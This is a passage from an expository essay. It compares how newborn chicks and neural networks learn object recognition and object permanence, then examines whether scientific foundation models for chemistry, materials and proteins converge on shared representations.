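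Pandey and colleagues consider the radius of 7.5 closest to the human eye and conclude that eyes like ours help the perception of shape develop. I put less weight on this conclusion, if only because the disc is so small.

After the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels for training, a disc of that radius covered about 7 of the 4,096 pixels. The network was almost colour-blind, and the fully grey retina gave an even stronger preference for shape. Real eyes also move and have some cones outside the centre, so people see colour wherever they look.

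A more realistic retina addressed some of these problems. It had a little colour at the edges, coarser vision away from the centre, and a centre that shifted to whatever was moving most. The transformers trained with it grouped more by shape on two sets of test objects, but on the original 16 their shape and colour scores tied at 0.44. Both retinas imitated human eyes and processed video from human adults, so these results do not yet explain how chicks come to perceive shape.

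The chick experiment that the simulated chamber was based on also tested a slightly different ability. Its chicks could distinguish an object with a purple circle and a yellow triangle from one with a purple triangle and a yellow circle. Both objects contain the same shapes and colours, so the chicks must have registered which colour went with which shape. A network that grouped by shape and ignored colour would fail this test.

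### Testing the match between chicks and networks

The linear probe learns from labelled images of both objects, whereas nobody tells a chick which object is which. Pandey and colleagues reply that the probe only measures what is already in the frozen network. The probe also did better than chance when it learned from a single viewpoint range and was tested on the other 11, so its success did not depend on labels from many angles. Even then, it had labelled examples of the unfamiliar object.

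They therefore devised a test without labels. They attached a decoder to each frozen time-based network and trained the decoder to reconstruct the images from the rearing phase, which showed only one object from one range. If the network recognised that object, the decoder should reconstruct it more accurately than an unfamiliar one. It did so for the convolutional network and three of the four transformers, but not clearly for the largest transformer. This test is much closer to what a chick does. But it compared averages over thousands of images, so even a small difference could be statistically significant, and it does not show how often a network would choose the right monitor.

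The researchers intended the virtual agent's path to cover the views available in the chamber, not to reproduce what any one chick saw, and they suggest linking the virtual camera to a real chick's head in future. The difference between the agent's views and a chick's became a more serious objection with the 2025 results, because transformers that received no head movements failed to group by shape. If chicks turn their heads less than the agent did, or at different moments, a transformer might not learn the same thing from their actual views. The convolutional network would probably be less affected.

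The amount of experience is also hard to compare. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an animal that takes in ten images a second and sleeps half the time receives about 3 million images in its first week. At that rate, the networks' 80,000 images correspond to about four hours. But the networks were trained on each image 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations.

People also chose the image alterations and the learning objectives. The objection about alterations doesn't apply to recognition from new angles, because the time-based networks managed this without artificial alterations. For grouping by shape, the answer depends on the artificial retinas. Time-based transformers without alterations recognised objects from new angles but grouped new objects by colour. These results are compatible because a probe, like an encoding score, can use a weak feature. A network could therefore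 contain enough information about shape to pass the first test, even if colour dominates the second.

For the objectives, the researchers cite evidence that animals learn from the order of what they see, and they based the 300-millisecond window on how long neurons fire after an image appears. Shortening the window to two frames changed little. Still, they took most other training settings from earlier machine-learning studies, where researchers had found values that worked well, and the chicks had no comparable tuning.

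A network could reach the right score in a different way from the chicks, so the researchers also compared errors. They correlated each time-based network's scores on the 12 ranges with the chicks' average scores. Nearly all the networks resembled the average at least as closely as a typical individual chick did. This is encouraging, but 12 ranges is a small sample, and some views may be hard for any learner because the two objects look alike from those angles. Repeating the comparison with untrained networks would show how much of the resemblance comes from the images alone.

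### Machinery that suffices and machinery that chicks have

The digital twin lets researchers test which learning machinery is sufficient in a given world. If a network with almost no built-in knowledge can learn to recognise an object from new angles in the chamber, the chicks' success does not prove that they were born with the skill. Wood's original argument assumed that the chamber offered too little experience to learn the skill from, and the networks show that it offers enough. Pandey and colleagues accept that the 2013 conclusion needs revision.

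The researchers instead claim that newborn brains contain powerful, generic machinery for learning from time. The experiments support this claim less well, because several different learners passed the test. Some learned from time and others from altered copies of single images, only some used convolution, and a labelled probe could succeed using features from an untrained 34-layer network. Chicks could resemble any of these, or none. They may also have begun learning inside the egg, where spontaneous waves of activity in the retina give the visual system something like training data. The researchers say that they don't know how similar the chicks' and networks' algorithms are, and that both might rely on small parts of an object instead of its whole shape.

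The variety of successful learners is more helpful for studying natural abstractions than for explaining chicks. Chicks do not learn from photographs or captions, and nobody selected them for their benchmark scores. When chicks and networks both recognize an object from a new side, the match therefore avoids several of the biases that networks share with one another. The chamber introduces a different bias, because people designed it to show one solid object on a plain white background, so neither chicks nor networks had to discover where the object ended and the background began.

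To find out which learning mechanisms chicks have, researchers need environments in which the candidate mechanisms would learn different things. Environments in which chicks fail to learn are especially useful. For example, *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks raised with line drawings perform at chance, so a good model of a chick should also perform at chance when raised with line drawings.

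## Where chicks and networks learn different things

If chicks fail to learn in a world where one network succeeds and another fails, the networks must differ in something that matters for learning there.

### Objects drawn in outline

Line drawings provide such a world. The three experiments in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* compared chicks raised with filled-in objects to chicks raised with line drawings of the same objects. Each chick's tests used the kind of picture it was raised with. The table shows how many chicks recognised their object or shapes more often than chance would predict.

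| What the chicks grew up with | Filled in | Outline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One object turning through 60° | 11 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
| One object turning through 360° | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| A sequence of four flat shapes | 8 of 12 | 1 of 10 |

In the first two experiments, the chicks imprinted less strongly on the outlines than on the filled-in objects, which probably lowered their scores. The outlines also differed in colour and contrast. In the third experiment, both kinds of shape were red and the chicks imprinted on them equally strongly, but they still failed to recognise the outlines.

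In the first experiment, however, the six chicks raised with outlines of one particular object did better than chance as a group. A chick with no preference might also see that two outlines differ but treat them as the same kind of thing. The safest conclusion is that chicks learn much less from outlines than from filled-in objects.

*Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* (2024), a short workshop paper, repeated the comparison using networks in digital twins of the chambers. Like the chicks, transformers with the time-based objective learned to recognise ordinary objects but not line drawings, while convolutional networks with the same objective learned to recognise both.

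Since the objective and the chambers were the same, the difference most likely comes from the architecture. Even a simple convolutional filter can find a line. One that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour turns the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 1, −1, 0, which marks a thin line wherever it falls. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) report in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* that even untrained convolutional networks represent edge orientation. Untrained transformers do not, and an outline on a white background probably gives them little to learn from.

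The workshop paper concludes that transformers can be accurate models of visual learning. The shared failure alone would be weak evidence for this, because a network can fail for many reasons, including poor settings. The evidence is stronger because the transformers learned from ordinary objects and failed only with outlines. But the chicks and transformers could still have failed for different reasons.

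The chicks may have failed because newborn brains need to see real surfaces before they can develop edge detectors. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Pandey and colleagues that newborn visual systems already have such detectors. Another possibility is that moving shading on a surface helps reveal an object's three-dimensional shape, but that can't explain the third experiment, which used flat shapes without shading. Researchers could test the role of edge detectors by giving them to a transformer before raising it with outlines. If the transformer then learned to recognise the outlines, a lack of edge detectors would be a poor explanation for the chicks' failure, because chicks hatch with these detectors.

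### Agents that have to act

The networks in these comparisons learned from images recorded along a camera path they didn't control. A chick chooses where to go, which determines what it sees next. In a newborn embodied Turing test, researchers therefore put a network in control of a simulated body, raise it in a digital twin of a chick's chamber and give it the same test as the chick. The agent passes if its behaviour can't be distinguished from a chick's.

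Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, used Wood's 2013 experiment, in which each chick grew up with one object turning through 60°. Their agents had a camera, a convolutional network with two layers, and a second network that chose whether to move, turn or stay still. The agents trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The only rewards came from inside the agent, through one of three kinds of intrinsic motivation:

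- Intrinsic Curiosity rewarded an agent when it failed to predict the result of its own action.
- Random Network Distillation rewarded it when it failed to predict how a fixed random network would encode an image.
- Contrastive Curiosity rewarded it for images whose representations were far from those of earlier images.

The researchers trained 26 agents with each algorithm in each of the four rearing conditions, 312 in total. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The researchers then froze its weights for 480 test trials to imitate the end of a chick's critical period.

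| Measure | Chicks | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time near the imprinted object, with a blank screen opposite | 88% | 59% |
| Share that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Share that recognised the object across new views | 87% | 5% |

Some agents imprinted even though no reward was defined in terms of the object. Agents with Intrinsic Curiosity imprinted most strongly, spending an average of 67% of their time near the object, while Contrastive Curiosity produced no preference on average. The object was the only thing moving in the chamber, so it was presumably a good source of surprises.

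Another 21% of the agents came to prefer the wrong object. During the test, the unfamiliar object appeared from the angle at which the agent had always seen its own object, so its pixels were usually a closer match to what the agent had seen. These agents seem to have learned one particular view rather than what the object looked like from different angles.

Despite this result, convolutional networks can extract the object's identity in such a chamber, as those with the time-based objective did. The agents had fewer layers and a different objective, and they had to use what they recognised to decide where to go. An agent trained to seek novelty may recognise its old object but have no reason to approach it. A linear probe on the agents' visual networks would help show whether they failed to recognise the object or recognised it but didn't approach it.

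The agents also varied much more than the chicks. The standard deviation of time spent near the imprinted object was 7 percentage points among chicks and 15 or 16 among agents with the same algorithm. Yet all the agents had the same architecture, and within a condition they differed only in their random starting weights and the experiences that followed from their own actions. The chamber and the reward allowed many outcomes for these agents, so something that chicks share must narrow the outcomes for them.

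### One object on one background

A harder version of the test measures whether a learner can separate an object from its background. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) used data from 35 chicks that had each spent five days with one object turning in front of one picture. The chicks then had to choose between the object they had seen and a new one, on familiar and new backgrounds.

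During rearing, the object and background always appeared together, so a learner that only records what occurs together has no basis for separating them. The chicks nevertheless recognised their object on every combination of backgrounds.

This time the agents received an explicit reward for imprinting, equal to the share of their field of view that the object filled. Nearly all learned to approach the object. But in the test their choices depended on the background. The basic agents chose at chance when both objects were on the familiar background or both were on new ones.

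Garimella and colleagues tried to fix this by changing one part at a time. They used larger visual networks, gave the agents a memory, trained them ten times as long, and replaced the camera with a simulated retina that registers only changes in brightness. They also inserted networks pretrained on large image collections, including DINOv2 and Segment Anything, which is designed to separate objects from backgrounds. None of these agents solved the task. Parts of the pretrained networks did separate the object from the background, so the researchers suspect that the agents had useful features but did not learn which ones to rely on.

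They suggest that chicks solve the problem with motion, because the object turns while the background stays still. The chamber therefore contains the information needed to tell object from background, and a chick may be disposed to treat things that move together as one thing. The simulated retina was not enough to give the agents this ability, perhaps partly because the background also changes on the retina whenever the agent moves. So a learner that lacks the right bias can fail to learn a category that follows a real regularity in the world.

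### A world where hidden objects teleport

The Turing tests keep the world fixed and replace the animal with a machine. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) instead kept the animal and changed a basic rule of its world, that an object continues to exist and moves along a connected path when out of sight. Psychologists call the expectation that objects behave this way object permanence.

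In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with one object that never went behind anything. In the tests, two screens rose from the floor of the virtual room. In the easier trials, the object moved behind a screen and stayed there for two minutes. In the harder trials, a screen moved in front of the object and carried it away, so the chick had to follow the screen to know where the object was. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen in the easier trials, and seven did in the harder ones.

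The second experiment used eight new chicks. For four of them, an object that went behind a screen always reappeared from behind the same screen. For the other four, it always reappeared from behind the opposite screen, without crossing the space between. Each chick saw thousands of examples of its rule and none of the other. During the tests, the screens stayed up, so the chicks received no further information about where the object was.

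During the first minute, all eight chicks, including the four from the unnatural world, spent more time near the screen where the object had disappeared. If those four had learned their world's rule, they would have gone to the opposite screen. With only four chicks in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest weakening of the expectation, but the chicks from the unnatural world clearly did not reverse it.

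Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence. Their results show this resistance for the kind of contrary evidence they used. It is less certain that object permanence develops before hatching, because the chicks had already seen an object move smoothly in the open for four days before the tests. They could have learned from this that objects do not jump, and then applied the lesson to hidden objects.

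Earlier experiments cited by Wood and colleagues make this a serious possibility, because chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence. The next table lists four possible sources of the expectation and the results we would expect from each.

| Source of the expectation | If objects teleport while hidden | If objects visibly jump |
| --- | --- | --- |
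| Circuits specified by genes | No change | No change |
| Learning before hatching that then becomes fixed | No change | No change |
| Learning from visible motion after hatching | No change | Impaired |
| Learning from hidden objects after hatching | Reversed | Little change |
| Result in chicks | No change | Impaired |

The results seem to fit learning from visible motion best. However, chicks raised with jumping objects also become worse at telling objects apart, so they may search badly because they don't recognise what they are looking for. Inherited circuits might also need ordinary visual experience to keep working. The results still count strongly against the idea that chicks learn object permanence by watching things disappear and return.

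### An expectation from the learner or from evolution

The teleportation experiment can be read as a clear case of learner structure. The expectation stayed the same when the world changed, so at least part of it must have come from the chick. It can also be read as evidence of world structure that the chick inherited from ancestors who evolved in a different world. *Wood's new preprint on object permanence*, an essay on the experiment, suggests that the chicks' behaviour may come from an inborn brainstem mechanism "designed by evolution to work in a world in which object permanence is valid".

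The essay offers a hunch about how such a mechanism could work. The brainstem would keep a map of the visual field that records where there is something worth approaching. When part of the scene moves, its record would move with it, and the record would persist for a while after the object disappears. This would lead a chick to the right screen, even when the screen had carried the object away. The mechanism would not learn from the object's later reappearance, so thousands of teleportations would leave it unchanged. Nobody has shown that the chick's brainstem works this way.

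If the hunch is right, the chicks may have a good rule for where to search but no general concept of a lasting object. The experiment cannot distinguish the rule from the concept because it measures only where the chicks stand.

### Flexible brains in structured bodies

Members of the same research group now defend a third view, in which genes determine less of what animals know. In the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge*, Justin Wood compares brain development to protein folding. A chain of amino acids settles into a shape that minimises its energy, without genes specifying that shape directly. Wood thinks a brain similarly develops structure by reducing its errors in predicting what comes next.

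*Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies* (2026) argues that the order in the brain's experience comes from the body. In this account, brains are general-purpose and highly adaptable, while bodies are specialised and relatively stable. A retina or a muscle filters and shapes what reaches the brain, so a general-purpose brain can develop specific knowledge, such as how to perceive objects. The body starts doing this before birth, by generating activity that gives the cortex its initial organisation.

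The group's best evidence for this early stage comes from simulations of the retinal waves that occur inside the egg. Pandey and colleagues set a wave simulator to values for chicks and trained transformers on up to 160,000 of its images, using the same time-based objective as in the chamber studies.

To test for edge detectors, the researchers showed the trained networks lines at ten angles from 0° to 90°. They compared the similarities between the resulting vectors with an ideal pattern in which similarity halves with each 10° step. No layer matched this pattern well before training, but the early layers did afterwards. The later layers grouped new objects by shape instead of colour, and deeper layers responded to larger areas of the image. *Generic fitting models learn edge representations from prenatal retinal waves* (Pandey, Wood and colleagues, 2026) likewise presents learned edge detectors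 as evidence against the view that genes specify them.

The edge result convincingly demonstrates what learning can do, especially since earlier studies had obtained edge detectors from simulated waves with quite different algorithms. The shape result is harder to interpret. If the simulated waves contained no useful colour information, colour could not have helped the networks during training. Grey images had also made transformers group by shape in the team's earlier work.

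The teleportation result is a problem for this view because a brain that adapts to whatever it can predict should have learned the unnatural rule, which was as regular as the natural one. Defenders can reply that the brain was flexible earlier, inside the egg. Wood and colleagues note that retinal waves are bounded, hold together and move along connected paths, much like objects. Connections between neurons also strengthen when the neurons fire in close succession, which favours things that change continuously. If a critical period then ended, the resulting expectation of continuous motion could become fixed before the chick had seen anything.

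This reply has two gaps. First, the chicks clearly continued to learn after hatching, since they imprinted on an object they had never seen before. A critical period would therefore have to fix their expectations about how objects move while leaving them free to learn what an object looks like. That is possible, but it would mean the newborn brain has a good deal of specific structure.

The second gap is that waves moving smoothly across the retina show continuous motion but may not show anything continuing to exist while hidden. The transformer study measured edges, shapes and the areas units respond to, not expectations about hidden objects. A direct test would be to train a network on retinal waves, fix some or all of its weights, raise it in the teleporting world and see which screen it approached. If it approached the opposite screen from the chicks, the waves would not be enough to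 explain the chicks' behavior.

Even if the network behaved like a chick, evolution would remain part of the explanation. The chick's own retina generates the waves, so their resemblance to moving objects also needs explaining. Natural selection may have favoured waves that prepare the brain for objects. The resemblance may instead have a simpler physical cause, because activity that spreads between neighbouring cells must follow a connected path. In either case, the brain could learn something true about the outside world from signals generated inside the eye.

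### When an inherited bias reflects the world

A simple model shows why the chicks' behaviour cannot reveal where their expectation came from. Suppose a chick hatches as if it had already seen $n$ hidden objects stay where they were, and then sees $m$ objects teleport. If it gives every case equal weight, it should expect the next hidden object to stay put with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

After 5,000 teleportations, a chick that starts with $n = 100$ should have almost abandoned the expectation, at 0.02, while one that starts with $n = 100{,}000$ should still hold it at 0.95. The high starting value could have come from evolution, over many generations in which hidden things stayed put, or from an accident of development. The chick would behave the same in either case, because its behaviour depends on $n$ and not on how $n$ arose.

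Whether the expectation is natural depends partly on its evolutionary history. If hidden objects had regularly teleported in the ancestral world, chicks that searched where their mother had disappeared would have lost her more often, and selection would probably have favoured a different bias. The world would then have shaped the bias, as trees shape a network trained on photographs of them, but through the survival and death of ancestors instead of the learning of one animal.

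A category can come from the learner and still be natural. The teleportation experiment supports the claim that object permanence comes from the learner, at least for chicks a few days old. It provides no evidence that object permanence is not natural, since the expectation that objects persist is correct almost everywhere outside the experimenters' chamber.

However, an inherited bias is not necessarily a reliable record of the world. Selection preserves what helped an animal to reproduce, given its senses and way of life, and this may differ from what would help another kind of learner. For example, human sensitivity to small colour differences could be adapted to natural scenes, but that would not mean every learner should divide the spectrum where people do. We can check a bias towards object permanence by tracking hidden objects with instruments that do not share that bias. A category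 such as "tree" is much harder to check, because the question is which grouping to use rather than where an object went.

Showing that object permanence is a natural abstraction would also require evidence from more than one lineage of animals that inherited it. Researchers could train generic networks on ordinary scenes, where things often pass behind one another, and test whether the networks learn to expect hidden objects to persist. If they did, two very different processes, learning within one network and selection over many generations, would have produced the same expectation.

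## Models trained on scientific data and the categories of science

Photographs, captions and even the chicks' chambers reflect what people can see and what they chose to show. Chemical formulas and protein sequences depend much less on human senses. For example, chlorine is a greenish gas and iodine is a dark solid, so a model that groups them together probably didn't learn to do so from their appearance.

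Science also supplies categories to compare models with. Chemists sorted the elements into groups long before anyone trained a neural network, and physicists later explained the groups by the arrangement of electrons in atoms. In astronomy, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Universe* that the success of astrophysics is itself evidence for a compact description of galaxies that does not depend on the type of observation, so researchers can compare models with the physical quantities astronomers already use. An earlier paper with the same title, by Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, used images and spectra of galaxies and found that larger models generally agreed more. The images and spectra come from two sensors pointed at the same galaxy, unlike a photograph and its caption.

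People still influence scientific data, though. They decide which compounds to make, which proteins to study and, in simulations, which equations to use.

### Element groups from a list of compounds

*Atom2Vec* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018), a fairly simple program, recovered much of the periodic table from the chemical formulas of about 60,000 inorganic compounds, without using their crystal structures or any of their properties.

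For each compound, the program takes each element in turn and records its environment, meaning the number of atoms of that element and everything else in the formula. $\mathrm{Bi_2Se_3}$, for example, provides one environment for bismuth (two atoms, with three of selenium) and one for selenium (three atoms, with two of bismuth). Suppose the database contains only $\mathrm{Bi_2S_3}$, $\mathrm{Bi_2Se_3}$, $\mathrm{Sb_2Se_3}$, $\mathrm{Sb_2O_3}$, NaCl and NaBr. The non-metals then have these counts:

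| Element | Three atoms, with two of bismuth | Three atoms, with two of antimony | One atom, with one of sodium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sulphur | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Selenium | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oxygen | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chlorine | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bromine | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sulphur and oxygen have no environment in common, so their rows have a similarity of 0, as do those of sulphur and chlorine. But selenium occurs in both the first and second environments, which suggests that those environments are alike. The program uses such links through singular value decomposition, which replaces the columns with a few directions chosen to preserve as much of the table as possible. If we scale each row to length 1 and keep the two strongest directions, the dot product of sulphur and oxygen rises to 0.5, while that of sulphur and chlorine stays at 0.

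The real table had 85 elements and 54,032 environments, which the program reduced to 20 numbers per element. Zhou and colleagues then grouped 34 main-group elements using a clustering algorithm, which repeatedly merges the closest items. The groups did not fully match those in the periodic table, although the paper describes them as "exactly the same". The alkali metals, the alkaline earth metals, the oxygen group and the halogens occupied different regions, but Groups III, IV and V merged into one large cluster. Thallium ended up near the alkali metals instead of with aluminium, and lead near the alkaline earth metals.

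These departures from the periodic table make chemical sense, because thallium often gives up one electron, as sodium does, and lead often gives up two, as calcium does. The program seems to have captured how elements combine, which only partly matches their columns in the table.

The clustering algorithm received no labels, which matters because a linear probe would have been nearly useless here. Unless the points are specially arranged, a linear classifier can perfectly reproduce about 92% of the possible two-way divisions of 34 points in 20 dimensions, so a researcher could have "found" almost any category with one.

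Human choices still entered in two places. First, Zhou and colleagues included the numbers of atoms in each environment. Elements in the same group usually form the same number of bonds, so these numbers already contain a good deal of information about the groups. For instance, bismuth combines with sulphur as $\mathrm{Bi_2S_3}$ but with chlorine as $\mathrm{BiCl_3}$. Without the numbers, sulphur and chlorine would have the same environment in these two compounds.

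Second, chemists filled the database. They often look for new compounds by replacing an element with another from its group, so the list may reflect the groups partly because chemists already knew them. One could check this by using only compounds discovered before Mendeleev published his table in 1869, though the list would be far shorter. The problem is worse for Mat2Vec, a method from 2019. *Distributed Representations of Atoms and Materials for Machine Learning* (2021) explains that Mat2Vec learned vectors for atoms from the words in millions of scientific abstracts. The scientists who wrote those abstracts had all learned the periodic table.

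Zhou and colleagues also used the vectors to predict the energy released or absorbed in forming crystals of the type $\mathrm{ABC_2D_6}$. A small network made more accurate predictions with the vectors than with each element's position in the periodic table. The comparison may favour the vectors somewhat, because the researchers padded the positions with random numbers to make both inputs equally long.

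### Fifty-nine models of matter

Atom2Vec is one learner with one kind of input. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models that differ in input, task and architecture. Some receive molecules as strings of characters listing the atoms and bonds. Others receive the positions of atoms, or the amino-acid sequences or folded shapes of proteins, and a few are ordinary language models. Many are interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of a collection of atoms and the forces on them.

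The researchers gave the models up to 50,000 structures from each of several datasets and took the vectors from the last hidden layer. If a model produced a vector for every atom, they averaged these over the structure. They used four measures:

- Centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of items that are close in both models, here among the 25 nearest neighbours.
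- Distance correlation compares all the distances in one model with all those in the other.
- Intrinsic dimension estimates how many variables are needed to describe where a model places its vectors.
- Information imbalance measures how well closeness in one model predicts closeness in another. For each item, find its nearest neighbour in model A and that neighbour's rank in model B, then average the ranks and multiply by $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of items. The result is near 0 if A contains the information in B, and about 1 if it contains none.

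Unlike the other measures, information imbalance has a direction. Suppose models A and B both represent the same 1,000 molecules. If the molecules' nearest neighbours in A have an average rank of 50 in B, the imbalance from A to B is 0.1. If their nearest neighbours in B have an average rank of 400 in A, the imbalance from B to A is 0.8. Model A contains most of what B represents, but B lacks much of what A represents.

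On small molecules, models with the same kind of input agreed most. But models that received strings also agreed with models that received atomic positions, and this agreement was closer than that between language and vision models in the original test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that these molecules were close to their resting shapes, so the list of atoms and bonds contains most of the relevant information. The strings therefore described the molecules more completely than captions usually describe images.

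The intrinsic dimension was also similar across architectures, at about 5 for small molecules and 10 for more varied structures. This is weaker evidence of convergence, because two models could each use five variables and still represent different things.

### Whether better models agree more

To test for convergence, the researchers measured how accurately the models predicted the energies of 1,000 materials from OMat24, a large collection of simulated inorganic structures. The more accurate a model was, the more it agreed with UMA Medium, the best one. The trend was similar for small molecules, though the best model there was a version of Orb-v3 and the researchers measured agreement by distance correlation.

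Shared training data could explain much of this trend. UMA Medium and many of the other models were trained partly on OMat24, and Edamadaka and colleagues found that on familiar materials, models with the same training data agreed more than models with the same architecture. Training on OMat24 could therefore make a model both more accurate on OMat24 and more similar to UMA Medium. The trend within single families is better evidence, since some models with the same family and training data also agreed more with UMA Medium as they grew larger and more accurate. But Shi and colleagues point out that nobody calibrated these scores against random pairings, so part of the increase could still come from chance agreement.

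One exception was MACE-OFF, which predicted the energies of small molecules well but agreed only weakly with the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and they note that Orb-v3 does much better than MACE-OFF on a more varied benchmark. Their explanation seems plausible, but if researchers dismiss every accurate model that disagrees as insufficiently general, the claim of convergence becomes very hard to refute. They therefore need an independent test of generality, such as this benchmark.

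The interatomic potentials were also trained on energies calculated with density functional theory, an approximation to quantum mechanics, and most of the materials models used the same variant of it. If the approximation makes two materials look more alike than they are, all the models may learn the same error. Orzack and Sober's objection to agreement between models therefore regains some force when the training data are calculated instead of measured.

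### Agreement on unfamiliar molecules

Models that have learned something general should still agree when their inputs change. Edamadaka and colleagues tested this with OMol25, a dataset that includes large, complex molecules very different from the crystals most of the interatomic potentials were trained on. The models' energy predictions became much less accurate.

The neighbour-based measure showed less agreement between models on these molecules than on familiar materials, but distance correlation and information imbalance showed more. Nearly all the models represented the same information, which was not enough for good predictions. Models also grouped by architecture on these molecules, rather than by training data as they had on familiar materials.

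Learners can therefore agree because they all miss the same information. If two models encoded only how many atoms of each element a molecule contains, their representations could match perfectly even though both omitted the molecule's shape. On familiar materials, by contrast, the inaccurate models disagreed with one another, so the agreement among accurate models there is more informative.

### Two verdicts on Orb-v3

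Another study, of how some of the same models handle rotation, reached a very different result. Turning a crystal does not change its energy, and the forces on its atoms turn with it. Researchers call a network equivariant if its architecture guarantees this behaviour, as MACE's does. Orb-v3 has no such guarantee, but the training of one version, called conservative, penalises departures from this behaviour.

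Edamadaka and colleagues found that the conservative version of Orb-v3 agreed strongly with MACE, while the version without the penalty agreed weakly. They conclude that training can replace a built-in symmetry. Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, compared seven models, including both versions of Orb-v3, on 282,847 atoms from 27,136 crystals. They found almost no neighbour overlap between either version and the equivariant models.

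Li and Walsh first converted each model's vectors into a common form. They chose 100 atoms as anchors and described every atom by its similarity to each anchor:

$$z = \left[\cos(e, a_1), \cos(e, a_2), \ldots, \cos(e, a_{100})\right]$$

Here $e$ is the atom's original vector and $a_1$ to $a_{100}$ are the anchors' vectors in the same model. The new vectors all have 100 entries, and each entry has the same meaning across models, even if the original vectors had different lengths.

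No pair of models had a neighbour score above 0.38. Li and Walsh calculate this score by dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined, so a score of 0.38 means that the lists have about 55% of their members in common. But for Orb-v3 and the equivariant models, both the score and this percentage were near zero.

Despite this, Li and Walsh present their study as evidence for convergence, because the broad layouts matched much better. Kakar's article for the researchers' university, *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, also emphasises the common patterns. All seven models placed elements from the same group close together, and fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine formed a smooth series. An untrained MACE network showed no visible chemical structure.

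This recovery of the element groups complements Atom2Vec's result, because the seven models learned from energies and forces instead of a list of formulas. The two results are not fully independent, since three of the seven models learned from the same database project that supplied Atom2Vec's compounds. The models also received each element's identity as an input, so they only had to learn which elements behave alike.

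Agreement was again much weaker for finer distinctions. Li and Walsh compared two crystal forms of titanium dioxide, which have the same composition. In each model, they subtracted one form's vector from the other's, then compared the result with the same difference in the largest MACE model. The cosine similarities were 0.14 to 0.47. For the overall vector of another material, a complex oxide, five of the six comparisons gave 0.79 to 0.87. The models' vectors therefore match better on what a material is made of than on how its crystal forms differ.

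### Why the studies may disagree

Shi and colleagues list several possible causes of the conflict over Orb-v3. Edamadaka's group averaged vectors over all atoms in a structure, while Li and Walsh compared single atoms. The two studies also used different structures and measures, and only one used anchors. Shi and colleagues propose applying both measures to the same atoms and structures, with and without anchors, but they have not run this test.

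Li and Walsh report that neighbour scores were higher before they converted the vectors, so the anchors probably account for part of the difference. They also found that rotating a crystal changed the Orb-v3 vectors of its atoms but not those from the equivariant models. A crystal's orientation could therefore change which atoms are neighbours in Orb-v3. Averaging over a structure might cancel some of this effect, which would make Orb-v3 look more like MACE in Edamadaka's study.

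In *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a linear formula could reconstruct one model's vectors from another's, instead of comparing neighbours. Across four potentials with different architectures, the average error was 0.66, where 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means roughly none. They conclude that the models encode chemistry in significantly different ways.

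That conclusion is fair, but an error of 0.66 leaves only about 44% of the variation unexplained, because the unexplained share is the square of the error. When the researchers fitted a separate formula for each small neighbourhood, the average error fell to 0.37, which leaves about 14% unexplained. Across versions of MACE trained on different datasets, the average error with a single formula was 0.31. The models evidently share much of their information but arrange it differently.

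Chorna and colleagues do not find the differences surprising. In principle, a potential could store the energy in one entry of its vector, fill the others with unrelated details about the atoms, and score just as well in training. The shared element groups are therefore better candidates for world structure than the exact positions of atoms in these representations.

### Proteins and shared ancestry

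A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Edamadaka and colleagues compared models given protein sequences with models given folded shapes. The agreement between them was nearly twice as strong as the best agreement on small molecules between models with different inputs. The researchers connect this to evidence that large sequence models implicitly learn the constraints that determine how a protein folds.

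Shi and colleagues also raise the possibility that a sequence model and a shape model could agree because of shared ancestry, even if neither had learned how a sequence determines a shape. Proteins that descend from a recent common ancestor usually have similar sequences and similar shapes, so one model could group them by sequence and the other by shape. The measure makes this more likely, because the 25 nearest neighbours were only 0.05% of the 50,000 structures and could be mostly close relatives.

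Shi and colleagues suggest testing this explanation by comparing every model with a simple reference representation built from the share of matching amino acids. Another test would include only one member of each protein family. If sequence and shape models still agreed about unrelated proteins, ancestry could not be the main reason for their agreement.

Some of the agreement may also come from shared training. Edamadaka and colleagues tested two of the models, ESM3 and ProstT5, on both sequences and structures, and these models had learned from both. This makes them more like CLIP than like separately trained image and text models.

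Shared ancestry is a real regularity, and each member of a protein family helps to predict the others. If ancestry explains the agreement, the models have still found a good candidate for a natural abstraction, though it is an easy one to find and not the one the researchers had in mind. Ancestry is also easy to find in genomes, because a program that only counts matching letters can recover much of the evolutionary tree. A genome model that groups related species should have to do better than such a program before we credit the grouping to anything more sophisticated.

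### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict well without using the category that scientists consider fundamental. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next positions of the sun and planets from their earlier positions, recorded at regular intervals, and its predictions were accurate even for new solar systems.

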